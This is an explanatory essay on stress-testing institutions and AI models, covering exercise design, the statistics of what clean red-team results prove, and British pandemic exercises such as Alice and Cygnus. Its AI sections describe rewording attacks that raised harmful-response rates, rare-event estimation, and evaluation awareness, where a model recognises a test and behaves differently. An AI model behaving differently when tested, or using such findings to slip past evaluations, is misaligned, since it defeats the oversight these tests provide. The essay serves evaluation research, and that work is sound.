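# Stress-testing institutions and AI systems against catastrophe: what the exercises reveal and what they miss

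## Kinds of stress test and the claims made for them

A stress test examines how an institution or a technical system would cope with a severe event that has not happened. Health ministries rehearse epidemics, armed forces play out wars on maps, bank supervisors calculate what a deep recession would do to lenders, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) try to make their own models misbehave before releasing them. The practice goes back at least to the 1820s, when two Prussian officers, von Reisswitz and his son, wrote rules for a *Kriegsspiel* (war game). The chief of the general staff saw it in 1824 and introduced it to the army, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017).

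Such trials are now routine in government. British law requires the main emergency responders to exercise their plans, as Ready Scotland's *Exercise guidance* explains, and the United States has a national doctrine for exercises, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) says that plans cannot be considered reliable until they have been exercised and shown to work. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) credits Ukraine's national exercise programme with improving the response to real emergencies. But the Cabinet Office also warns that exercises cannot predict the future exactly. What a test establishes depends on its form and its organisers' aims.

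### The main forms

In a tabletop exercise, officials sit in a room and say what they would do as a scenario unfolds, without moving vehicles or switching on emergency systems. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* consists of two such exercises, in which the US cybersecurity agency discussed AI security incidents with companies, federal officials and foreign partners. The agency used the second exercise to try out a draft playbook for such incidents.

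In a live exercise, people carry out the response with real equipment. Americans call the largest kind a full-scale exercise, and *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US federal emergency agency FEMA, ranks it as the most demanding type of exercise. Evaluators can measure the crews against targets written in a fixed form set by the HSEEP doctrine, such as containing and beginning to clean up chemical releases at a given number of sites within a given number of hours. A functional exercise is only partly live, because a command centre works in real time but the ambulances are usually simulated.

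A war game adds an opponent. The sides make decisions that change each other's situation, and umpires or rules settle the results. A red team also plays the adversary, though not always in a game, to find ways a plan, an organisation or a machine can fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to the Prussian war game, where red pieces stood for the enemy. AI red-teaming is a structured attempt to find flaws in an AI system, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation.

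A scenario stress test needs no players. A bank supervisor specifies bad conditions, such as a collapse in house prices and a rise in unemployment over three years, and analysts work out each bank's losses and the capital it would have left. In the annexes to their guidance, *Exercising Best Practice*, British emergency planners instead use "stress test" to mean a discussion much like a tabletop exercise but more adversarial. The boundaries between forms are blurry. DEWH, a British defence war-gaming unit, offers a range from facilitated discussion through tabletop exercise to full adversarial war game.

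| Form | Who usually runs it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Emergency planners in ministries, agencies and companies | A report on gaps in the plans, with proposed fixes |
| Live exercise | Emergency services, armed forces, operators of hazardous sites | Observed actions and times, set against a standard |
| War game | Defence ministries and staff colleges | A record of decisions and their consequences |
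| Red team | A unit independent of the plan's owners, or outside specialists | A list of ways in which the target fails |
| Scenario stress test | Central banks and financial supervisors | Projected losses and remaining capital |
| AI red-teaming | AI developers, their contractors, government institutes | Examples of harmful or incorrect behaviour, and how to provoke it |

### A tabletop exercise from start to finish

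In May 2016 the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and Public Health England ran Exercise Vector, the worked example in *Simulation exercises in public health settings* (Moulsdale, Turner and colleagues, 2021). Planning took five months. The organisers first settled on one aim, to practise national plans for a major outbreak of a mosquito-borne disease, and on objectives such as recognising the outbreak and communicating the risk to the public. They then wrote a story to fit, in which dengue fever spreads over 19 days of early summer. They divided it into six "injects", pieces of new information that controllers give players at set times, and checked each one against the objectives.

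The first inject was dated 19 May. A neighbouring country suspected an outbreak in a small town 100 km from the border, with five probable and a hundred suspected cases, and final laboratory confirmation was pending. Each table had 45 minutes to discuss whether the players' countries needed more information, and from whom, and whether they should file a report in the European early warning system. The players wrote their answers on a sheet for the organisers to collect, and each table shared its three main points with the room.

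The neighbouring country then confirmed dengue, and there were unconfirmed reports of cases at home. The next inject confirmed the home cases and added hundreds of suspected ones. Mock news stories and social media posts prompted the players to draft a press release, and a request for a situation report made them write down what they had done so far. In the last inject, several countries had dengue, there were problems with vaccine supplies, and insecticide was running short.

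In Moulsdale and colleagues' method, play ends with a "hot debrief" on the spot, where participants say what went well, what did not, and what they would change. A "cold debrief" follows a few weeks later, once people have had time to think about causes. Evaluators combine their own notes with the response sheets and questionnaires in an after-action report, which describes what the exercise showed and what should change. An accompanying improvement plan gives each fix an owner and a deadline. Moulsdale and colleagues insist that the findings be called "lessons identified", not "lessons learned", until somebody has made the changes.

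Organisers tell players to accept the scenario, however artificial it is. If players don't take an expected action, or take it too slowly, controllers can add an extra inject to put them back on course. Both rules make sense for practice, but less so when the exercise is meant to reveal whether the officials would have gone off course.

### Four purposes

That tension exists throughout the field because organisers run stress tests for at least four reasons, often several at once: to find faults, estimate how often they occur, certify that a system is safe, and train people.

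A search for faults succeeds if it finds even one real fault that the owners did not know about. In 1905 Major General Grierson of the British Army ran a five-month war game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels, but in the game only 22 were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. A single game was enough to reveal the problem. By this standard, a test that finds no failure is a disappointment. The Cabinet Office takes this view, saying that if an exercise shows a perfect plan, the organisers have probably wasted a chance to exercise something else.

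Estimating how often a system will fail in use takes many trials under conditions that resemble that use. A red team looking for the worst case cannot estimate this rate, because it chooses the attacks most likely to succeed. It could find ten successful attacks on a system that fails constantly or on one that fails once in a million ordinary uses. A tabletop exercise cannot estimate the rate either, because it is a single trial of one group of people on one day.

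Certification is the most demanding use of a stress test. The examiner declares that a system will hold under a stated range of conditions, and the declaration is justified only if systems that pass go on to hold and systems with the fault fail the test. The second condition is easily overlooked. Checking it takes a positive control, a system known to have the fault, which is put through the same test to see whether the fault is caught. Statistical analysis can then show how much confidence a run of clean results supports. Emergency exercises are poorly designed for certification. Moulsdale and colleagues advise against any pass/fail objectives because they want steady improvement, but the Cabinet Office describes plans as "reliable" once exercised, which encourages people to read the result as a certificate.

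A training exercise succeeds if participants perform better afterwards than they would have without it. It can succeed even if it finds no faults, because participants still benefit from practising a sound procedure.

Ready Scotland lists validating plans, developing staff and testing procedures as reasons to hold exercises, and a single exercise can serve all three if it goes well. But when a duty officer does the wrong thing, the evaluator cannot tell whether the plan was bad or the officer had never practised it. The Emergency Planning College (2016), the British government's school for emergency planners, therefore makes it a rule to train people before exercising the plan. Francis McHugh, writing about war games for the US Naval War College in 1966, advised designers to choose either giving commanders experience or giving them information as the main purpose.

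### Prediction and conditional prediction

Predictive validity is the degree to which test results match what later happens outside the test. Checking it requires a backtest, which compares the test's predictions with later outcomes. Suppose examiners score fifty hospitals for readiness and an epidemic then strikes all fifty. They can check whether the high scorers lost fewer patients, after allowing for how hard the epidemic hit each hospital. If the test gives only a pass or a fail, they can compare how often the hospitals in each group failed during the epidemic. If both groups failed equally often, the test has no predictive validity.

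Most stress tests offer something more modest. A conditional prediction is a forecast of what follows if a given scenario occurs, with no claim about whether it will occur. A supervisor who projects that a bank would survive a ten per cent fall in national income is not forecasting the fall. If the fall never comes, the projection is neither right nor wrong, because events have not put it to the test. Write F for the failure of the institution and S₁, S₂ and so on for scenarios that do not overlap and that together cover everything that might happen. Then

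P(F) = P(F | S₁) P(S₁) + P(F | S₂) P(S₂) + …

A stress test gives evidence on one factor in this sum, say P(F | S₁), but none on how likely S₁ is, and usually little on the scenarios that nobody wrote. Anyone who concludes that a bank is safe because it survived the test is assuming the rest of the sum.

### Where a test can mislead

There are four points at which a result can fail to carry over to the real event.

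A stress test's scenario may leave out what later happens. Admiral Nimitz told the US Naval War College in 1950 that officers had played the war with Japan there in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them, except the kamikaze attacks. The Ministry of Defence cites this as a success for war games. It was a success because a great many games together covered most of what happened, but it does not show that any single game foresaw the war. Britain's preparations before 2020 covered a much narrower range of scenarios. Hallett concluded in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", influenza.

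Every stress test contains a model of the system, even if nobody has written it down, and that model may be wrong. In a bank calculation it is a set of equations, and in a war game it is the umpires' rules. In a tabletop exercise it is whatever the participants believe about their own organisation. For example, an official may say that the laboratory can process 5,000 samples a day, and the discussion moves on without anyone ringing the laboratory to check. Majumdar and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI red-teaming. They argue that testers concentrate on the AI model alone and neglect the software, users and institutions around it, where failures also arise.

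People and AI systems may behave differently when they are being tested. Moulsdale and colleagues recommend giving participants at least two months' notice of the date and sending them the plans to read beforehand, but in a real outbreak the same people may be on leave. The Cabinet Office says that participants lose interest in an unrealistic scenario and may stop acting as they would in an emergency. A similar problem in AI is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

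Finally, those in charge may not act on the findings. Hallett lists a failure to learn enough from past exercises among the flaws in British preparations. An institution can therefore fail even after an accurate test. Anyone who judges exercises by later disasters has to distinguish exercises that missed a weakness from those that found one nobody acted on.

### Too few disasters to check against

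Catastrophes are rare, so few tests can be compared with a real event that would expose these errors. Weather forecasters can check yesterday's forecast every morning, but a country that rehearses a pandemic every year and suffers one every forty years has only one real pandemic to check forty exercises against, and by then its staff and plans have changed. Exercises for a nuclear war between great powers have no real case to be compared with.

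A useful test can also make its own forecast wrong, because people fix the faults it finds. Grierson's game ended with France beaten before British troops could intervene. British planners then reworked mobilisation and the Channel crossing, and in 1914 the expeditionary force was in the right place in time. The Ministry of Defence gives the game much of the credit. The game was wrong as a forecast of 1914 but worked as a search for faults, though nobody can rerun the war without it to find out how much it mattered.

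Without data on outcomes, organisers tend to rely on evidence from the exercises themselves. Moulsdale and colleagues ask whether an exercise led to better performance, and their example of proof is an updated plan that has held up in another exercise. That would show that an institution has got better at exercises, but not that it has got better at handling outbreaks. Evidence of the latter has to come from smaller emergencies that happen often enough to count, or from the few occasions when the rehearsed disaster happened.

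## What a passed or failed test proves

Even when there has been no disaster to check a test against, probability theory limits what the result can show, and the limits differ for failures and passes. If a red team twice gets an AI model to write instructions for making a nerve agent, the model can produce them, however often it refused before. If the red team gets nothing in 500 attempts, the next one may still work. A pass only puts an upper limit on how often the failure happens, and when the failure is rare, that limit can be far above the true rate.

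A second attempt matters because a single failure may be the grader's mistake. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) put 313 harmful requests to five language models and had another model judge the answers. With one answer per request and the randomness switched off, the judge flagged 1.6% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, as harmful. With the randomness on and 10,000 answers per request, it flagged at least one answer to 74% of the requests. A single refusal therefore proves little, even about the request refused. But a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once even if every answer were harmless. Such errors probably explain only a minority of the 74%, since the same judge flagged just 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, but someone still has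 to read a flagged answer before treating it as proof.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes in a row, we can ask which failure rates would have made such a run surprising, where "surprising" by convention means a chance below 5%. The borderline rate satisfies

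(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is no higher than three divided by the number of clean trials.

This is the rule of three. It appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and regulators now use it to set an upper limit on the estimated risk of side effects that no trial participant had. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of the rule and complained about those who reported zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their own series of operations.

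Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example was a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first 167 patients to receive the new one had none. The rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's rate of serious reactions at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's rate, so the result could not rule out that the new agent was ten times as dangerous.

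Most radiologists would find an upper limit of 1.8% too pessimistic, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) explains why. The rule that produces this limit ignores everything known before the trial. Suppose the radiologists expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure that its risk was under 0.75%. After 167 patients without a problem, they should be 95% sure that it is under 0.11%. The whole difference between 0.11% and 1.8% comes from their prior beliefs. Relying on such beliefs is reasonable for a drug that resembles an older one with a long record, but harder to justify for an AI model with abilities that no earlier model had.

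The rule of three gives an upper bound on a failure rate, not an estimate of it. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the supposedly cautious bound as the false-alarm rate made the disorder look less likely, giving her a 1.8% chance of having it, compared with 5.3% using a rate based on expert advice about the test.

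One AI example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. If a model refuses all 520, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for prompts of that kind is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails once in 10,000 such prompts has about a 95% chance (0.9999⁵²⁰) of passing the whole set, but its failures could still be frequent in use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, even a one-in-a-million behaviour could occur thousands of times a day.

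### How far a clean result should shift belief

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to work out what a developer may claim after a clean test. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and such companies have an interest in how buyers value testing, but the arithmetic is simple enough to check with a calculator.

The method compares two hypotheses. Either the model fails at a worrying rate, p₁, or it fails at an acceptable rate, p₀, which Kaur usually sets at half of p₁. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of seeing it under the first hypothesis divided by the chance under the second:

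Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds of the worrying rate before the test by the likelihood ratio, Λ, gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither rate, and a ratio near 0 means it strongly favours the acceptable one. If 520 prompts produce no failures, and the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate 1 in 2,000, Λ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the worrying rate a probability of 44%.

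Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean prompts needed to reduce the odds to a chosen fraction τ of what they were:

n ≈ −ln τ / (p₁ − p₀)

The choice of τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, should release a model only after the evidence shifts the odds a hundredfold toward safety, so τ is 0.01. Reaching that threshold takes 915 prompts without a failure if the worrying rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The table lists Kaur's figures for comparing each rate with half that rate, along with the chance that a model failing at the full rate would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts.

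| Failure rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Clean prompts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The figures would be about half as large if the alternative were a model that never fails. They also apply to judging a single model. Showing that a new version fails half as often as the old one is harder. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

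Rarer failures take more prompts to test for, so any limit on the size of a test implies a failure rate below which a clean result is too weak as evidence. Kaur sets the limit at 100,000 independent prompts. With that many, a clean result can halve the odds only if the failure rate is above about 1 in 72,000, and can shift them a hundredfold only if the rate is above about 1 in 11,000. Below the boundary, Kaur argues, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, lies below it, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

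The limit of 100,000 is a judgement about budgets, and computing power alone would allow much more. Angell and colleagues generated over three million answers from each model, but from only 313 requests. Different prompts are harder to find than answers are to generate.

### When a clean result outweighs a failure

A pass can be stronger evidence than a failure about how often a model fails. Suppose that the model given the 520 prompts fails either 2 times in 1,000 or 1 time in 1,000, with equal probability. By Kaur's formulas, a run with no failures lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 37%. A run with exactly one failure raises it only to 54%, because one failure in 520 prompts would be unsurprising at either rate.

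In a test of 520 prompts, a clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the worrying rate is about 1 in 750. At higher rates, the clean run is stronger evidence. Kaur compares rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, where a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Both results favor the lower rate, though, because a model that fails once in 100 prompts should fail about five times in 520. If the worse rate starts with a probability of 50%, a single failure lowers it to 13% and a clean run lowers it to 7%.

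For rare failures, the order reverses. When the test has to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 20,000, one failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean run. For a nerve agent, people usually care whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, and on that question no number of clean prompts provides nearly as much evidence as one reproduced failure. If the testing procedure raises a false alarm once in a hundred times, a reproduced failure raises the odds that the model can produce the output a hundredfold, while a clean run hardly changes them.

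### What counts as one trial

All these formulas assume independent trials, and test-writers rarely produce them. They tend to start from a few templates and reword each one many times. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse many of the others, so each new version adds less information than a new request would. Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

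effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 for unrelated prompts to 1 for prompts that always give the same result. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and recommends statistical models that represent the dependence directly.

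Published reports often omit the information a reader needs to make the correction. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model had given a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were harmful. A reader can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, which is the rate more relevant to users. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate published with exact counts of both failures and trials.

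The same problem is worse with a skilled attacker. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each shaped by the model's reply to the last, has run one trial, which is the whole campaign by that expert with that much time and those tools. A second trial requires a different expert who starts without any notes from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to abuse the method by counting each attempt as a separate trial.

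One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Kaur illustrates this with made-up percentages that do not describe any real red team. Suppose that a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since an unsafe model resists it with probability 0.1 and an acceptable one with probability 0.9. Matching that with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failed campaign of the first kind. The share of attacks that succeed, which is the figure red teams usually report, therefore cannot establish how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

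### Checking that the test would find the fault

A developer can't know that a red-teaming campaign catches 90% of unsafe models without running it on models known to be unsafe. This kind of test is called a positive control. The developer can train a copy of its model to give dangerous answers, hand it to the red team without saying which copy it is, and count how often the team finds the problem. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate. Without that rate, nobody can calculate how strongly a clean result suggests that a model is safe, because the red team may simply be bad at finding problems.

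A drug trial can also report no adverse effects because the investigators didn't look thoroughly enough. If they never ask patients about headaches, for example, they will record few. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool trial results, tells them to check how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

The control needs enough trials. A red team that finds the planted fault in ten out of ten trials has shown, with 95% confidence, only that it finds such faults at least 74% of the time. The planted fault must also resemble the one that people fear. A model that developers have trained to misbehave openly may be easier to catch than one whose fault arose by accident, and evaluation awareness could widen the gap. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure, since it requires models that everyone agrees are acceptable.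 Kaur advises using an upper bound on it, so that any error understates the evidence from a clean result.

### Tests drawn from the wrong population

If a model passes a test of 100,000 prompts without a failure, the result puts an upper limit on its failure rate for similar prompts. That limit applies to real use only if there is reason to think users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Suppose a model fails only on requests in Welsh, and the test contains none. The model will pass however many prompts are added from the same source, while a Welsh-speaking user may see failures every day.

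Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real opening messages from people chatting with AI systems. By two measures, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is unsurprising, since the test prompts were designed to be harmful. Kaur accepts that the comparison doesn't show how closely they resemble real attacks, of which no large public collection exists.

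Even if harmful prompts are harder than ordinary ones, passing a test made of them shows that a model will be at least as safe in ordinary use only if the test prompts are the hardest of their kind. Evidence from rewording suggests that they aren't. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobia about once in eight million tries with the original wording, and 28% of the time with the worst of the 25 rewordings. They chose the worst case deliberately, but users will collectively try far more than 25 wordings.

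Prediction works better when the tested population matches the one being predicted. Angell and colleagues measured failure rates on a random 30% of the reworded requests, and the results closely predicted the worst rates in the other 70%. A developer could aim for such a match by replaying real conversations with a new model before release.

### Whether a cleverer search escapes the bound

Adaptive search is the strongest challenge to Kaur's boundary, because real attackers learn from each attempt and target the places where the model looks weak, rather than drawing prompts at random. A good enough search might find a one-in-a-million failure in a few hundred attempts. If it found no failures, that would be much better evidence than finding none with a few hundred random prompts.

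Kaur replies first that the formula already covers such a search, provided that the whole search counts as one trial and its detection rates are known. On this view, a clever search crosses the boundary by separating safe models from unsafe ones more sharply, and the evaluator has to demonstrate this with a positive control. Kaur's second reply concerns a model that recognises the test and decides once how to behave throughout it. Every answer then depends on that decision, so more attempts can reveal the decision but not what the model would do elsewhere. Kaur admits that this second argument is not a proof, and calls adaptive search the most important open question for the theory. The boundary would move if someone showed that the number of trials needed to find a rare failure grows more slowly than the failure's rarity.

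Statisticians have techniques for estimating the probability of rare events, and researchers have begun to adapt them to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks an unlikely event into a chain of likelier steps. One in a billion is the same as nine successive steps of one in ten, and each step is easy to estimate. Parulekar and Liu tested the method on events with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, and it often beat the alternatives when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. They do not offer it as certification. The models they tested had between one and four layers, far fewer than any commercial chatbot, and the event was a single word-fragment in the output. Some of the estimates were much too low, which would make a model look safer than it is. The method also searches the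 model's internal states, and some of the states it finds may not correspond to any text a user could type.

Angell and colleagues worked with larger models. They altered each model's internal workings to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original failure rate from 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 were enough for a rate of about 1 in 10,000. If that reduction held for rarer failures, it would move Kaur's boundary from 1 in 72,000 to near 1 in a million. The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it, which companies seldom give outside testers. The gain in efficiency can also be much smaller. Liu and colleagues instead abandoned unpromising answers halfway and put the effort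 into promising ones. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000 in a very small model, their best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and a version that used a poor signal to judge which answers were promising was less efficient than plain sampling.

The objection is right in principle, but the gain so far is perhaps one order of magnitude on models of realistic design. That gain does nothing to solve the population problem, because even an efficient estimate applies only to the set of prompts it was made for.

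### What one tabletop exercise can show

Kaur writes about AI models, and extending the argument to emergency exercises is an inference. The same arithmetic applies, but with far fewer trials. A tabletop exercise counts as one trial. Exercise Vector, the rehearsed dengue outbreak, had six injects, but each built on the one before, so they don't count as six separate trials.

If a plan passes a single exercise, the equation behind the rule of three becomes 1 − p = 0.05, where p is the upper bound on the plan's failure rate, so the bound is 95%. At the usual level of confidence, one pass rules out only plans that would fail more than 95% of the time in such a scenario. Ten independent passes lower the bound to 26%. A ministry that held one exercise a year would need 59 years of passes to lower it to 5%.

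A clean result might be stronger evidence if exercises were good at telling sound plans from bad ones. Suppose an exercise exposes 80% of bad plans and wrongly faults 20% of sound ones. A clean result would then cut the odds that the plan is bad to a quarter of what they were. To find the true percentages, organisers would need a positive control. They could write a fault into a copy of the plan, such as a laboratory with half its stated capacity, and see whether the players noticed. The players would probably miss it in a discussion where nobody phones the laboratory. The result also may not apply to a real outbreak, because officials who have had time to prepare don't represent those who will be on duty when one starts, and a single scenario doesn't represent the range of possible outbreaks.

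Exercises yield more than a pass or a fail. An evaluator can see why a plan held up and can count the vaccine doses in the warehouse, which is direct evidence however few trials have been run. The calculation applies to inferring "we are ready" from "nothing went wrong". A fault that turns up in the discussion is stronger evidence, as Grierson's missing transport ships were in 1905. The scenario or an umpire's ruling may still have produced the fault, but officials can usually find out by checking the real ships, stocks or telephone numbers.

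## Pandemic exercises held before Covid-19

Covid-19 is one of the few disasters to occur soon after governments had rehearsed something like it. British officials held exercises on outbreaks of several diseases between 2003 and 2018, and American officials finished a large influenza exercise in August 2019, four months before the first reports from Wuhan. The British record is more complete because Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, had legal powers to obtain the exercise reports and question ministers and officials about what they did with them.

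Exercise Shipshape, one of the earliest British exercises, covered most of what later went wrong during the Covid-19 pandemic. It took place in June 2003, after the country's first case of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by a relative of the Covid-19 virus. Its lessons concerned contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. But Britain had only that one confirmed case of SARS, and the next pandemic, the swine flu of 2009, was mild. Hallett thinks that swine flu gave the British governments a false sense of security.

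In March 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, four English hospitals rehearsed the arrival of infected patients. Each hospital was confident that it could treat one patient, but treating several at once raised serious problems. The National Health Service (NHS) then set up four treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds each. Hallett counts this as a success in preparing for a small outbreak, but nobody adequately considered what would happen if such a disease spread widely.

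### Exercise Alice

Exercise Alice, held in London in February 2016, came closest to the Covid-19 pandemic. Its scenario was an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, which is deadlier than Covid-19 but less infectious. The outbreak began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts.

Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed whether Britain should make people isolate or only ask them to, whether it could use hotels, and whether the law allowed it to restrict movement. Someone suggested a pragmatic approach of asking people to stay at home and having health specialists contact them every day. Governments across the world were arguing about the same choices four years later.

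The exercise produced 12 actions, including developing a diagnostic test for MERS with a plan for scaling up capacity, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The Department of Health, which had commissioned the exercise, was responsible for assigning the actions but never did. Its most senior official, Christopher Wormald, told the Inquiry that staff had partly carried out some of them. They never completed the South Korean paper or the quarantine plan. By September 2016 the department had put its work on East Asian quarantine methods on hold, in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise".

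South Korea, meanwhile, had responded to its own outbreak by adding hospital isolation beds and building a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it used them to find and isolate early cases of Covid-19. The British health department conceded in a September 2020 review that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have led it to start building testing systems earlier. This is good evidence that neglecting Alice did harm, because the department had no reason to exaggerate its own mistake.

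It is harder to say how much harm the unfinished actions caused. Ben Dyson, giving evidence for the department to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), accepted that expanding testing was a lesson of Exercise Alice, but said that nothing in the exercise report pointed to the need for testing on the industrial scale that Covid-19 required. Public Health England, the agency then responsible for infectious disease control, used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. Even if officials had completed all 12 actions, they might have built a system for only hundreds of patients.

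British scientists quickly developed a reliable test in January 2020, but by March a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity had temporarily halted widespread community testing, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news summary of the Inquiry's November 2026 report on testing and tracing. In addition to the warning from Alice, a group of disease modellers advising the health department had discussed the effect of limited laboratory capacity in January 2017. Public Health England replied that it had done everything it could about the problem and was unlikely to use private laboratories.

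### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. It lasted three days and involved more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health services, local emergency groups and six prisons. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the committee that runs the British government's response to a crisis. In the scenario, an influenza pandemic was in its seventh week and would infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 more deaths than normal. Covid-19 went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the UK, according to the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), part of its new pandemic strategy.

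The evaluators listed 22 detailed lessons. Organisations had planned separately. Players relied on their memories of swine flu instead of reading the plans, and few understood what a pandemic affecting half the population would involve. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would need a lot of support. The health service, social care and the services that manage the dead all lacked the capacity to expand. The evaluators concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

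During the exercise, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, to authorise emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. Hunt refused, which led officials to write new protocols for such decisions. Reviewing a written plan might not have revealed that a minister would refuse to carry it out.

### What happened to the findings

In February 2017 a sub-committee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic influenza, with the prime minister, Theresa May, present. It agreed that the government should consider asking people outside essential services to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. Nobody at the meeting referred to the main conclusion of Cygnus, that the country's preparations were insufficient.

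A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board began work the following month, with chairs from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health. Its work plan covered the reorganisation of hospitals, social care, excess deaths, staff absence, emergency legislation and communications. It omitted all three ideas the sub-committee had just agreed to pursue.

The board soon fell behind schedule. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. The programme was originally due to finish in early 2018, but that April two ministers reported that much had been achieved and more remained to be done, and promised another update in early 2019. The board then did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European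 Union without a deal. The board next met on 23 January 2020. The sub-committee that had requested the board last met in February 2017.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, knew about Cygnus and the board. He told the Inquiry that this was "reassuring" because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". Hammond had warned about resources almost a year before Hancock took office, and the board stopped meeting within a few months of his appointment.

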